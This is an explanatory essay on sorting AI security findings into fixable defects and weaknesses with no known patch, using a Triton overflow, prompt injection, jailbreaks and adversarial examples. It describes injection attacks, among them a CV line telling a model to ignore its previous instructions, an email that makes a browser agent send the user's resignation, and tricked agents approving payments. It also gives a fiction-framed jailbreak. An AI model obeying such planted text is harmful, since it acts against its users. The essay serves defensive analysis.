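# Irreducible and remediable weaknesses in AI systems: how security teams can sort findings that no patch can close

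## Background: how security teams handle flaws, and how a language model handles text

Vulnerability management means finding security flaws in computer systems, deciding which matter, and removing them or limiting the harm they can do. Its routines were developed for mistakes in code, which a programmer can usually correct. AI systems contain many such mistakes because a model always runs inside ordinary software, including a server that takes requests, libraries that do the arithmetic, and often a web page and a database. They also have security problems that come from the way a model learns from data or processes language. Security teams using the older routines rarely had to decide whether a problem of this kind could be fixed the way a bug in code can.

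A finding is a security problem that somebody has reported or discovered in a particular system, before anyone has decided what kind of problem it is. It counts as a vulnerability if it meets the definition of one. A widely used definition comes from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers and vendors handle such reports. It defines a vulnerability as any set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate a security policy, including an unwritten one such as "only the account holder can read these messages". CERT/CC counts design decisions, configuration choices and unexpected interactions between systems among the causes, along with software defects. The definition therefore covers conditions that few people would call a bug, and it applies whether or not a remedy exists.

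### One ordinary flaw, from report to closure

Companies use NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server to run trained models and answer requests to them over a network. In *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* (2025), an engineer in their first month at the security firm Trail of Bits describes running a code scanner over Triton for practice. The scanner flagged a risky way of reserving memory, and the engineer found through some manual work that it led to a buffer overflow, in which a program uses more memory than it has set aside and overwrites adjacent memory or crashes.

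For each incoming request, Triton counted the segments that held the request's data and reserved 16 bytes per segment on the stack, a small region of memory for short-lived data. A web client could raise that count by splitting a message into any number of chunks. Each chunk took 6 bytes to send and made the server reserve 16. The engineer's script sent 523,800 chunks, about 3 megabytes of traffic, which required about 8.4 megabytes of stack and crashed the server. Authentication on most of the affected routes is optional and off by default, so an attacker often needed no account. The engineer also tried to use the crash to take control of the server, but failed.

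Trail of Bits reported the flaw to NVIDIA, whose product security team confirmed it. In this step, called triage, the vendor's staff reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is and decide who has to act.

The flaw then got an identifier, CVE-2025-23310. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public list that gives each vulnerability in a product its own number, so that vendors, customers and makers of scanning tools know they mean the same flaw. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the organisation with the closest claim to the product, usually its supplier, gets the first chance to assign the number. NVIDIA has that role for its own products and issued this one. A CVE record must include at least one affected product and the type or cause of the flaw. It should also list fixed versions, but a number can be assigned before a fix exists.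 The Triton record, which the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) reproduces, covers all versions before 25.07 and lists the cause as CWE-121, a stack-based buffer overflow.

That second code comes from CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration), a catalogue of the kinds of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities. MITRE's *About CWE* defines a weakness as a condition in a software, hardware or service component that could, in some circumstances, help introduce a vulnerability. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) orders the labels from broad to narrow. A CWE entry names a kind of mistake, a CVE number names one case of it in one product, and an instance is a particular machine that runs the faulty version.

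NVIDIA also scored the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10 using CVSS (the Common Vulnerability Scoring System), which rates how an attacker gets in and what damage could follow. An attacker can reach Triton over a network, and the attack is simple and needs neither an account nor any action by a user. The damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability could each be high. OSV's *TensorFlow has Heap-buffer-overflow in AvgPoolGrad* describes an overflow in TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library. That flaw has the same ratings for how an attacker gets in, but it affects only availability, so it scores 7.5. Trail of Bits only managed to crash Triton, so the gap between the two scores reflects what a better attacker might do. Trail of Bits thought more serious damage was realistic because the security firm Wiz had disclosed another Triton flaw that suggested the same.

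The score does not measure how likely an attack is. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". For the Triton flaw, GCVE also shows an estimate from EPSS, a separate system, of the chance that attackers will exploit the flaw within the next 30 days. In late October 2026 the EPSS estimate was just under 2%. Teams also have fewer independent scores than before. CVE submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and NIST (2026), the US standards agency that runs the database, announced in April that it would no longer routinely add its own score where the organisation that assigned the CVE number had already supplied one.

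NVIDIA's patch moved the reservation from the stack to the heap, a larger pool of memory, and added code that returns an error if the memory runs out. The number of chunks in a request no longer matters because the faulty operation is gone. NVIDIA released the change in version 25.07 on August 4, 2025, with regression tests, automated checks that warn developers if a later edit restores the old pattern.

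A company that runs Triton starts its work at about this point. NIST's guide to patch management describes a cycle in which an organisation learns that a flaw affects its machines, plans a response, carries it out, verifies that it took effect and keeps checking that it stays in place. The team can close the finding once every instance runs version 25.07 or later and the re-test passes.

Companies that cannot upgrade Triton immediately might put it behind a proxy that rejects requests with an unreasonably large number of chunks. This makes the attack harder but leaves the vulnerable code in place. Spring and colleagues would call that a mitigation, which is a measure that reduces the impact of a vulnerability without removing it. A fix, or remediation, removes the vulnerable code or retires the vulnerable system. NIST's guide uses "mitigate" more loosely, for patches as well as firewalls,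 but the narrower usage lets a reader of the ticket tell whether the flaw is still there. NIST still distinguishes patching and upgrading as the only responses that eliminate a vulnerability completely and keep all the software's functions. Whatever risk remains after fixes and mitigations is residual risk, which someone with the authority to do so must accept or refuse.

### What has to hold for the routine to work

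The Triton case went smoothly for four reasons. NVIDIA owned the code and was willing to change it. The flaw affected specific versions that anyone could list. A script reproduced the crash, so both sides could agree on whether the flaw was present. And a new release eliminated the flaw.

Ordinary bugs strain these assumptions too. Tokarev and Itach (2026), in *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, reported ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp, a popular open-source program for running language models on one's own computer. They could not complete the disclosure process with the project's maintainers and got their CVE numbers through another company, VulnCheck. When they checked a build on June 1, 2026, five of the ten flaws were still unpatched. A flaw thought to be fixed can also remain partly open. NVD's *CVE-2026-27940 Detail* (2026) describes an overflow in llama.cpp that let attackers write at least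 528 bytes past the end of a buffer. The maintainers had already fixed a similar bug in the same file, but that fix missed some places, which a second patch in build b8146 covered. Flaws like these can be fixed by writing a patch or making an existing one more thorough.

The idea of an affected version is even less useful when the flaw is not confined to one program. Spring and colleagues distinguish flaws in a configuration, in an implementation (the code a supplier ships), in a protocol that many programs share, and in an algorithm. Every product that uses a flawed algorithm inherits the flaw. Their example is MD5, a method of computing a short fingerprint of a file. Researchers found practical ways to produce collisions, in which two different files have the same fingerprint. A better implementation does not help, because every correct implementation of MD5 produces the same collisions.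 The remedy is to stop relying on MD5 for security. The CVE list has an entry for MD5, but Spring and colleagues observed in 2020 that vulnerability managers had met few such cases, the last probably in 2008, whereas existing practice works well for a buffer overflow in TensorFlow.

### How a language model handles text

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next token is. Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and each has a number. The model computes the probabilities with a neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights.

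Training sets the weights. The developer's software feeds the model a passage, compares the probabilities it computes with the token that comes next, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the right token more probable. Mathematically, training lowers the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. After repeating this over an enormous quantity of text, the developer trains the model further on examples of good answers and on judgements about which of several answers is better. This later stage trains a chatbot to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Refusal is a tendency spread across the weights rather than a rule written by a programmer, so a reviewer can't point to the line of code that produces it in the way the Trail of Bits engineer could point to the call that reserved the memory.

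Suppose a law firm uses an assistant built on such a model. The developer has written a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that tell the model to help the firm's staff and keep client names confidential. A lawyer asks for a summary of the morning's email. The application fetches the emails and joins the system prompt, the request and the emails into a single sequence of tokens, which is the model's only input. Applications usually put markers between the parts, and developers train models to give the system prompt priority, but the markers are also tokens, and giving the system prompt priority is only a learned tendency. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data within that sequence.

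The model generates its answer one token at a time. The software picks a token according to the computed probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the calculation again. The pick usually involves chance, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Developers can remove this randomness by always taking the most probable token, though small differences in the order of the hardware's arithmetic sometimes still change the result.

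This complicates re-testing. One run of the Triton script against an unpatched server was enough to show the flaw, while an attack on a model may work on some attempts and fail on others. Testers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed in a stated test. Suppose an attack works 5% of the time and each attempt is independent. A tester who tries it once will most likely see it fail, but an attacker who tries it 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰).

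A model on its own only produces text, but it can act when a developer connects it to tools. The developer describes the tools in the prompt, such as one that searches a mailbox and one that sends email, and tells the model what format to use when a task needs one. When the model produces output in that format, the surrounding program carries out the action, adds the result to the sequence and runs the model again. A model connected to tools in this way is an agent. Search results may contain text written by strangers, so outside material can keep entering the sequence while the agent works. Tools also increase the harm an attack can do. David C advises designers to assume, for planning purposes, that the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools.

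### Attacks and failures that involve the model itself

Prompt injection, a term from 2022, occurs when a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application, and the model does so. This is indirect prompt injection, because the candidate only supplied a document and never had access to the recruiter's system.

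In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who gets the model to produce output that the developer trained it to withhold. For example, a user asks a chatbot how to break into a neighbour's wireless network and gets a refusal, then asks for a scene in a novel where a character explains the method step by step, and gets the method. An attacker can combine the two techniques, for instance by hiding jailbreak text in a web page that an agent will read.

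Adversarial examples are older than chatbots and affect all kinds of trained classifiers. An attacker alters an input, often so slightly that a person would not care, and the model puts it in the wrong class. For example, a few stickers on a stop sign can make a car's camera system read it as a speed limit sign. Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. For example, a spammer might open many mail accounts, send spam to them and mark every message as legitimate. If the mail company trains its next filter on those marks, the filter will let the spammer's messages through.

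Hallucination does not require an attacker. The model produces a fluent but false statement, such as a recommendation to install a software package that does not exist. Usually this only wastes a programmer's time, but it becomes a security problem when someone notices which package names a model tends to invent, publishes malicious code under one of them and waits for programmers to install it.

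## What it means for a weakness to have no fix

NVIDIA's patch for Triton prevented the overflow for every possible request, and the server kept working. Nobody has found an equally complete fix for prompt injection, jailbreaks or adversarial examples. Writers on AI security call these problems inherent, unsolved or unpatchable, but they use those words to make quite different claims. A team deciding whether to wait for a patch needs to know which claim it is relying on.

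A weakness is irreducible if it follows from how a model learns or processes language, and no known change removes it while preserving the product's function. The label applies to a particular kind of model, function and security policy. It means that nobody knows how to build a system on that kind of model that performs the function and satisfies the policy for every input.

The law firm's email assistant shows why all three matter. It runs on a language model that reads the system prompt, the lawyer's request and the emails as one sequence. A claim about such models would not apply to a model with a separate, enforced channel for instructions, if somebody built one that worked as well. The function matters because a firm that only wants to know how many emails each client sent can use an ordinary program to count them. That program doesn't interpret the emails, so nothing written in them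 can redirect it. A firm that wants summaries needs a system that interprets text written by strangers.

Whether a weakness can be fixed depends most on the security policy it violates. An assistant that summarizes email can't follow the policy "Nothing in an email may affect the summary", because a summary has to depend on the emails. Prompt injection violates the policy "Nothing a stranger writes may act as an instruction to the assistant", and no known change to the model guarantees that policy. "The assistant may not send anything outside the firm" is much easier to enforce, because the developer can remove every tool that sends data out. That policy then holds even though the model is still as easy to mislead.

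A fix must work for every input because attackers choose the input. A change that stops 99.9% of attacks is a valuable mitigation, but attackers will look for the remaining 0.1%.

### Proved impossible, no known fix, not fixed yet

The strongest claim about a weakness is that no fix can exist. This claim requires a proof, and a few such theorems apply to learning systems. Each theorem covers only systems that meet its assumptions, so a weakness in a product that doesn't meet them may still be fixable.

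A weaker claim is that nobody knows a fix that keeps the function. The evidence for it is a record of failed attempts and an explanation of why they fail. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) cites adversarial examples against image classifiers, which researchers have studied for over a decade with little progress on robustness. The claim would stop being true if someone invented such a fix. Until then, a security team can treat the weakness as irreducible, because the team can only deploy fixes that exist.

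The weakest meaning of "no fix" is that a flaw has not been fixed yet. Five of the ten llama.cpp flaws that Tokarev and Itach reported were still unfixed in June 2026. Nothing about language models prevented a patch, so such flaws are remediable defects however long they stay open.

### Why a parameterised query has no counterpart in a prompt

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made the best-known case for the middle claim in December 2025, when it compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack that has a fix. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. Suppose the law firm's website has a box for looking up a client, and the programmer builds the query by pasting whatever the visitor types between the quotation marks in `SELECT * FROM clients WHERE name = '...'`. A visitor who types `x' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation early and adds a condition that is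 always true, so the database returns every client.

A parameterised query keeps the command separate from the visitor's text. The programmer writes `SELECT * FROM clients WHERE name = ?`, and the database works out the structure of that command before it puts the visitor's text in place of the question mark. The text can't change the structure, so the database looks for a client named `x' OR '1'='1` and finds none. David C stresses that this holds for any input. The programmer doesn't have to anticipate particular attacks, and the website can still look up clients.

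A language model never fully separates the instructions in its input from the data. Its one operation is to compute probabilities for the next token, and every token in the sequence can influence the result. David C concludes that the usual defences, such as marking which text is data or training the model to prefer the developer's instructions, impose this distinction on a technology that does not contain it.

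That conclusion rests on an argument about mechanism, which falls short of a proof. An ordinary computer's memory also contains only numbers, yet hardware can keep code and data apart. David C's example is the Memory Tagging Extension in ARM processors, which labels memory by its purpose and enforces the labels. So the lack of a built-in distinction doesn't settle the matter alone. The argument depends on where enforcement happens. A processor checks a memory tag by a fixed rule that the contents of the memory cannot change, whereas the effect of a label in a prompt depends on the same weights, in the same calculation, as the text it labels.

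The other obstacle to a fix is that the weakness comes from something users want the model to do. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares prompt injection with attacks on the old telephone network. That network carried its control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a caller who played the right tones could operate the switches. Telephone companies ended this by moving the signals to a separate channel, a system known as SS7. Callers lost nothing because they didn't need their voices to control the exchange, but people do want text to control a language model. If a client's email says the hearing has moved to Thursday and asks the firm to bring the signed lease, a useful assistant notices the request and may act on it. Schneier calls this responsiveness to data "a feature, not a bug" and says it is also what makes prompt injection possible.

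David C therefore suggests another comparison, the confused deputy. This is a program with privileges its users lack, which an attacker tricks into using those privileges on the attacker's behalf. In the textbook case, a compiler has permission to write to a company's billing file. A user without that permission asks the compiler to save its output under that file's name, and the compiler overwrites the bills. The remedy is to check each request against the permissions of whoever made it.

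A model connected to tools is also a deputy. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, in guidance written jointly with the NCSC and agencies from the United States, Canada and New Zealand, describes an agent that approves purchases and has broad access to a company's finances. An attacker who has compromised a minor tool in the agent's workflow sends it carefully worded requests, and the agent changes contracts and approves payments under its own trusted identity. The textbook remedy is hard to apply inside the model. The model computes a payment request from all the text in its input, and nothing in that computation reliably records whether the finance director's sentence or the attacker's caused the request. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" for this reason. One workaround is to cut the agent's privileges to those of the least trusted person whose text it has read, which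 limits what a confused model can do but doesn't make it any less confusable.

The NCSC's claim is easy to overstate. David C wrote that it is "very possible" that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be, which is the middle claim plus a forecast. He goes further in one sentence of the same article, writing that the risk "can't be mitigated", but the advice that follows is about reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks, so "mitigated" there has to mean "fixed". News coverage made the claim stronger. CyberScoop reported that models "cannot distinguish between different inputs", although trained models do tell instructions from data most of the time, without a guarantee that they always will.

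### OpenAI's comparison with scams

Two weeks after the NCSC article, OpenAI made a similar forecast through different reasoning in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which is about a browser agent that reads web pages and clicks and types on the user's behalf. OpenAI likens prompt injection to online scams and social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information or access) and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It also wrote that the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic security guarantees "challenging", though David C would probably have used a stronger word.

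The comparison to scams explains why attacks keep changing, since a fraudster who fails with one story tries another. It is less helpful for judging whether a fix exists. The Decoder, a technology news site, objected that users can be trained to spot scams, but only OpenAI can repair its model. It argued that the comparison therefore shifts responsibility or suggests that gullible agents are acceptable because people are gullible too. The objection is fair about responsibility. But employers don't rely on training alone to protect themselves from staff who might be fooled, and the comparison is more useful when it includes their other safeguards.

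OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) describes a customer service worker who can issue refunds and whom some customers will inevitably deceive. The worker's employer sets rules and also uses software to cap refunds. OpenAI recommends asking what controls a person in the agent's position would have and building those. The same article reports that an attack email, styled as a routine follow-up about restructuring, worked on ChatGPT in half of the tests. According to OpenAI, filters that sort inputs into malicious and harmless usually miss such messages because spotting them is as hard as spotting a lie. OpenAI does expect a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a person would, but that means a lower failure rate than a person's, not immunity.

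By July 2026, the rate was very low on some tests. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes an attacking model that OpenAI trains against its own products. GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest product model at the time, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. If that rate held and attempts were independent, an attacker would still have a 63% chance of at least one success in 2,000 attempts. The corresponding chance for a correctly parameterised query is zero by construction. The improvement is large and compatible with the forecast of December 2025.

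Over the same period, British advice changed more in emphasis than in substance. The NCSC had already written in 2023 that prompt injection "may simply be an inherent issue with LLM technology". The joint guidance of May 2026 states that agents inherit the vulnerabilities of the language models inside them, and tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. In August the NCSC called for sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls, according to *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026). The NCSC and OpenAI both now put more weight on limits outside the model, but they still differ on what to do with the remaining risk. David C advises that a system whose security cannot tolerate that risk may be a poor use for a language model, while OpenAI wants users eventually to trust its browser agent as they would a security-aware colleague.

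### Where in a system the flaw sits

The four levels that Spring and colleagues distinguish help explain why some flaws are much harder to remove than others. At each higher level, more people have to change something before the flaw is gone.

A configuration flaw is specific to one installation. Spring and colleagues give the example of a Linux machine on which any user can alter the directory that holds basic system programs. The software is sound, so the administrator can fix the problem by correcting the permissions. An implementation flaw such as the Triton overflow requires a patch from the supplier, which every customer must then install.

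Every program that follows a flawed protocol has the flaw, and if one supplier departs from the protocol on its own, its product may no longer communicate with the others. To fix the flaw, the designers or a standards body must publish a revision, and suppliers must adopt it. Replacing a flawed algorithm takes more work because protocols build on it. It requires finding a substitute, revising the protocols that use the old algorithm, and then updating implementations and configurations.

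Some flaws in machine learning come from the training method itself. In 2020 CERT/CC warned that an attacker can make classifiers trained by gradient descent misclassify inputs at will. Gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights slightly to reduce its errors, has been used to train neural networks since the 1980s. No standards body owns it, so nobody can issue a revision, and nobody has a list of the products that depend on it.

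But height alone does not make a flaw irreducible. Spring and colleagues compare gradient descent with floating-point arithmetic, the standard way for computers to handle fractions. Floating-point arithmetic produces rounding errors, which have caused vulnerabilities when handled carelessly. Programmers know how to handle these errors safely, so each careless program has its own fixable flaw. Spring and colleagues knew of no secure way to train a model with gradient descent. The CVE rules of the time made the same distinction: a flawed specification got one shared number if there was no secure way to use it, and a separate number for each affected product if there was. Prompt injection resembles gradient descent in this respect. Every application that puts untrusted text into a model's input inherits the weakness, and the application's developer can't remove it by writing better code.

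### Flaws that stay open for other reasons

Many flaws, such as SQL injection, stay open for years without being irreducible. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, and by David C's account attacks peaked around 2010 before better defaults made them rare. A fix was available throughout the worst years, but most websites had not applied it.

"Won't fix" means the supplier has decided not to repair a weakness. It may think the repair too expensive or the harm too small. "By design" means the supplier intended the behavior. Triton's authentication, for example, is off by default on most of the affected routes because NVIDIA chose that setting, and NVIDIA could choose another. A supplier can apply either label to a prompt injection report or to an ordinary bug, so a customer can learn from the label what the supplier plans to do, but not whether a fix is possible.

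MD5 is a more instructive precedent because whether its weakness can be fixed depends on the policy. An MD5 fingerprint has 128 bits, which allows 2¹²⁸ fingerprints for a far larger number of possible files, so some files must share one. The same is true of any method with fixed-length fingerprints, so none can meet the policy "no two files ever share a fingerprint". Security depends on the weaker policy that nobody can find two such files in practice. MD5 fails that one too, but newer algorithms such as SHA-256 do the same job, and nobody has published two files that share a SHA-256 fingerprint. A product that uses MD5 can therefore remedy the flaw by switching algorithms, even though MD5 itself can't be fixed. No such substitute is available for the language model in an email assistant.

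A weakness can persist even when a better design exists, if people can't easily move to it. Internet routing is an example. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell their neighbours which addresses they can reach. The original protocol can't check these announcements, so a network that makes a false one can draw in traffic meant for somebody else. Engineers have since designed ways to sign and verify routing information, but these give full protection only when many independent networks adopt them. Sinha and colleagues call BGP inherently insecure and too entrenched to replace. This legacy lock-in is a problem of coordination and cost.

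Of the two precedents, BGP and Spectre, Spectre is closer to the AI case. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions come next and starting on them early, and Spectre attacks recover secrets from the traces that wrong guesses leave behind. A processor that never guessed would be immune but much slower. As with prompt injection, attackers exploit behaviour that customers pay for. The industry has responded to both Spectre and BGP by blocking particular exploits where it can, making attacks harder and adding layers of defence.

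Sinha and colleagues think AI has one advantage because its users are not yet locked into insecure designs the way the internet is locked into BGP. That advantage may not last. David C warns that developers are on course to embed generative AI in most applications. If somebody then invented a model that reliably separated instructions from data, prompt injection would stop being irreducible, but earlier applications would still have to be replaced.

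### Why retraining is not an ordinary patch

Developers do change models in response to attacks, and they often describe these changes as fixes. To harden its browser agent, OpenAI trained a second model to attack it. The attacking model writes a malicious text, a simulator runs the agent on it, and the attacking model revises the text using a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. One such email made the agent send the user's resignation to their chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trained the agent against the successful attacks and released the new version to all users. OpenAI calls this a "discovery-to-fix loop", and its *GPT-Red* (2026) also describes finding vulnerabilities to fix them before wider deployment.

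Such training makes attacks succeed less often. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a method called Fake Chain-of-Thought, which fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. Help Net Security puts the rate on GPT-5.6 Sol below 10%. That is a large reduction for an attack that OpenAI already knew about and trained against, but the result is still a success rate, whereas NVIDIA's regression tests for Triton have to pass every time.

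The underlying difference is that researchers do not know what lines of code to alter or what algorithm to use instead, as Spring and colleagues observed. Retraining adjusts many weights at once, and those weights also produce the model's ordinary answers. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), a report on a workshop of security and AI specialists, warns that retraining may be expensive or infeasible and can make a model worse at legitimate work. That decline is avoidable at least sometimes, since OpenAI measured no loss of capability and no increase in needless refusals in GPT-5.6 Sol.

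Version numbers are also less useful for AI models. A Triton customer who reads "Fixed in 25.07" knows which release to install, but models have no reliable equivalent. Some organisations update their models continually with new data, and others tune separate copies of a central model on many devices. Musser and colleagues note that attacks and mitigations may not transfer well between such versions.

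Suppliers sometimes record retraining as a fix. Apple closed CVE-2019-8760, a flaw in its Face ID software, by "improving Face ID machine learning models", without publishing details. The change may have stopped the reported attack completely, but outsiders cannot tell whether it also stopped similar attacks.

A formal definition of a patch would help, but it depends on specifying the set of attacks. Let f be the old version of a system, f′ the new one and A the set of attacks. Then f′ is a patch if it respects the security policy on every input in A and does its job at least as well as f on every other input. A is easy to specify for Triton, where it is every request with enough chunks to exhaust the stack, but each obvious way of specifying it for an AI model fails.

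- If A is a list of known attacks, f′ can pass by learning to reject those examples. David C points out that an attacker has infinitely many ways to rephrase an instruction.
- If A contains every input within a small distance of a legitimate one, mathematicians can work with it, and much of the research on adversarial examples does. Spring and colleagues object that real attackers have no reason to stay within the distance. Somebody who can alter a file can usually alter all of it, and researchers have evaded systems that detect people by wearing a T-shirt with a printed pattern.
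- If A contains everything that a sensible person would call an attack, the definition covers the right cases but nobody can compute it. Musser and colleagues ask whether sunglasses count as an attack on face recognition. "Approve this application" is an instruction when the recruiter writes it and an attack when the candidate does. A program that could always tell the difference would already have solved the problem that the patch is meant to solve.

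Replacing "every input" with an acceptable error rate avoids having to specify A exactly, and Spring and colleagues consider such policies. But the rate depends on which inputs the tester draws, and attackers deliberately supply inputs that would otherwise be rare. After retraining, a team can therefore record how often a stated set of attacks succeeded against a particular version of the model, but it has no basis for recording that the flaw is gone.

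## Why some weaknesses come with learning and language processing

Researchers have offered several explanations for the repeated failure to patch prompt injection, jailbreaks and adversarial examples. These concern how a language model takes in text, how any trained model learns to tell inputs apart, and limits that researchers can prove mathematically. None of the explanations is conclusive, so it may be that the right patch just hasn't been found yet, and the gaps in them show where a fix could come from.

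### One channel for instructions and data

The case that David C and Schneier made about prompt injection comes down to four premises:

1. Trusted instructions and untrusted text reach the model as a single sequence, and the same weights process all of it.
2. Nothing in that calculation enforces where a piece of text came from.
3. The task requires the content of the untrusted text to influence the output.
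4. An attacker chooses the untrusted text.

If all four hold, the developer can't guarantee that a stranger's text will influence the output only in permitted ways, however well the developer trains the model.

The usual reply is that careful developers no longer paste everything together. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) gave a model separate inputs for the prompt and the data. A small program filtered out anything in the data that could disrupt the format, then joined the two inputs with reserved marker tokens, and training taught the model to follow only instructions in the prompt. Today's chat interfaces are similar. The application sends a list of messages, each with a role such as system, user or tool, and *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) notes that a well-written library keeps text from breaking out of its role. So if a stranger can put a working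 marker into an email, the application has a remediable defect, and filtering out the reserved tokens fixes it for every input.

But the messages still end up in one sequence, and a stranger can imitate a marker in ordinary characters or simply write the way a user would. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the genuine markers or such imitations have more effect inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role markers and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the marker from the model's internal numbers. Because the passages were identical, the probe could only learn the effect of the markers. They then took 200 real conversations and wrapped the users' words in markers for tool output. Across four models, the average probability the probe assigned to user text was still 76% to 88%,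 and the average for tool output stayed below 20%.

The confusion also predicted whether attacks worked. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, success rose from 2% for the injected text that the probe scored as least like user text to 70% for the text it scored as most like it. A related jailbreak test suggests the link is causal. The attack text imitated a trusted role, and when Ye and colleagues had it reworded to remove the imitation but keep the argument, success fell from 61% to 10%. The probes covered models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so larger ones might separate roles better. In the models tested, though, role markers are only one of several cues to a text's role, and an attacker controls the others.

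### Models that carry a label for the source

Some newer designs challenge the premise that nothing in a language model's calculation enforces a distinction between text from different sources. A model first turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the word "send" normally gets the same embedding in a system prompt as in a stranger's email. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes the embeddings of data tokens by taking their numbers in pairs and rotating each pair by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). The application decides which tokens count as data, and no wording in an email can undo the rotation.

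A probe could then distinguish instructions from data perfectly from the model's first layer onward. When Zverev and colleagues gave injected text the embeddings meant for instructions, the model obeyed it almost twice as often, so the label also affected behaviour. But a model can still obey injected text even when it has perfect information about where the text came from. Averaged over six models, attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark but only from 45% to 36% on another. These models had no training against attacks, which might have lowered the figures further, and the tests covered only single exchanges.

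Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, went further and restricted how the model uses untrusted text. They modified attention, the step in which the model computes how much each token should draw on the tokens before it. The application sorts all tokens into four groups: the developer's instructions, the model's own output, text from the user or another permitted source, and untrusted text. When a token from the model or the user would draw on an untrusted one, the design adds a large negative number to the attention score. Adding −10, for example, would multiply the untrusted token's relative weight by e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005.

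Injections succeeded at most 0.03% of the time against three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, on three benchmarks unlike the training data. Two attacks optimised with full access to one model's weights succeeded less than 2% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues switched the penalty off, injections succeeded between 8% and 98% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark, so most of the protection comes from the penalty.

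The labelling in these experiments favours the defence. In both the training data and the held-out test set, the planted instruction is labelled untrusted while the document around it carries a permitted label. A real email program can't label text that finely, because the only information it has is that the whole email came from outside. If it labels the whole email untrusted, the model can barely read the email it is supposed to summarise. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design suppresses legitimate retrieved content just as thoroughly as an attack, and suggest finer groups or an additional detector. The design works by dropping the requirement that untrusted content influence the output. That is a real fix for products that can do without this requirement, but the law firm's email assistant can't.

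Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, doubt that separating instructions from data is the right goal. They describe an email that requests a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. The approval is a factual claim, so a perfect separator would pass it along as data, and the agent would still have to decide whether to believe it. An agent that disregards all such claims will also disregard genuine approvals. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) uses the term judgement manipulation for attacks that steer an agent's decision without containing any instruction. An agent that reviews scientific papers is exposed to such attacks because it has to read a paper to judge it.

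Training for separation can make an agent's judgement worse. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested a model trained with *SecAlign*, a successor to StruQ, by asking it to summarise emails that invited an automatic reply. The user had asked only for a summary, but the model sent the reply in 85% to 88% of cases, compared with 50% to 54% for the model it was built from. They suggest that the training may have suppressed responses to typical attack wording without teaching the model whose permission counts. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) still lists separation, "if attainable", as a key research problem and calls for a precise definition of it.

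### Boundaries learned from examples

*SecAlign* (2024) also shows how a model can learn the wrong boundary. Its training rewarded a model for answering the developer's instruction and penalised it for answering one planted in the data, but the planted instruction nearly always came at the end. Chen and colleagues later found that the model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, including the user's own. After they moved about half of the planted instructions to the beginning, a 70-billion-parameter model completed 84.5% of a set of agent tasks, up from 15.5%. "Ignore instructions in the data" and "ignore the last instruction" both fitted the original examples, so the training did not favour the rule that the developers meant.

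The same gap between the intended boundary and the learned one produces adversarial examples. In 2014 Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy offered an explanation that needs only addition and multiplication. Suppose a classifier detects stop signs in greyscale pictures of 100 by 100 pixels. Each picture is a list of 10,000 brightness values between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The classifier multiplies each value by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, adds the results and a constant, and labels the picture "stop sign" if the score is above zero.

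An attacker who wants to lower the score darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, but 10,000 of them together lower it by 1.0. A picture that scored 0.6 now scores −0.4, although no pixel has changed by more than 1% of the range from black to white.

Random noise of the same size barely changes the score, because most of the small changes cancel out. Its typical effect is √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01, a hundredth of the attacker's effect. A tester who only tries noisy pictures would conclude that the classifier is very robust.

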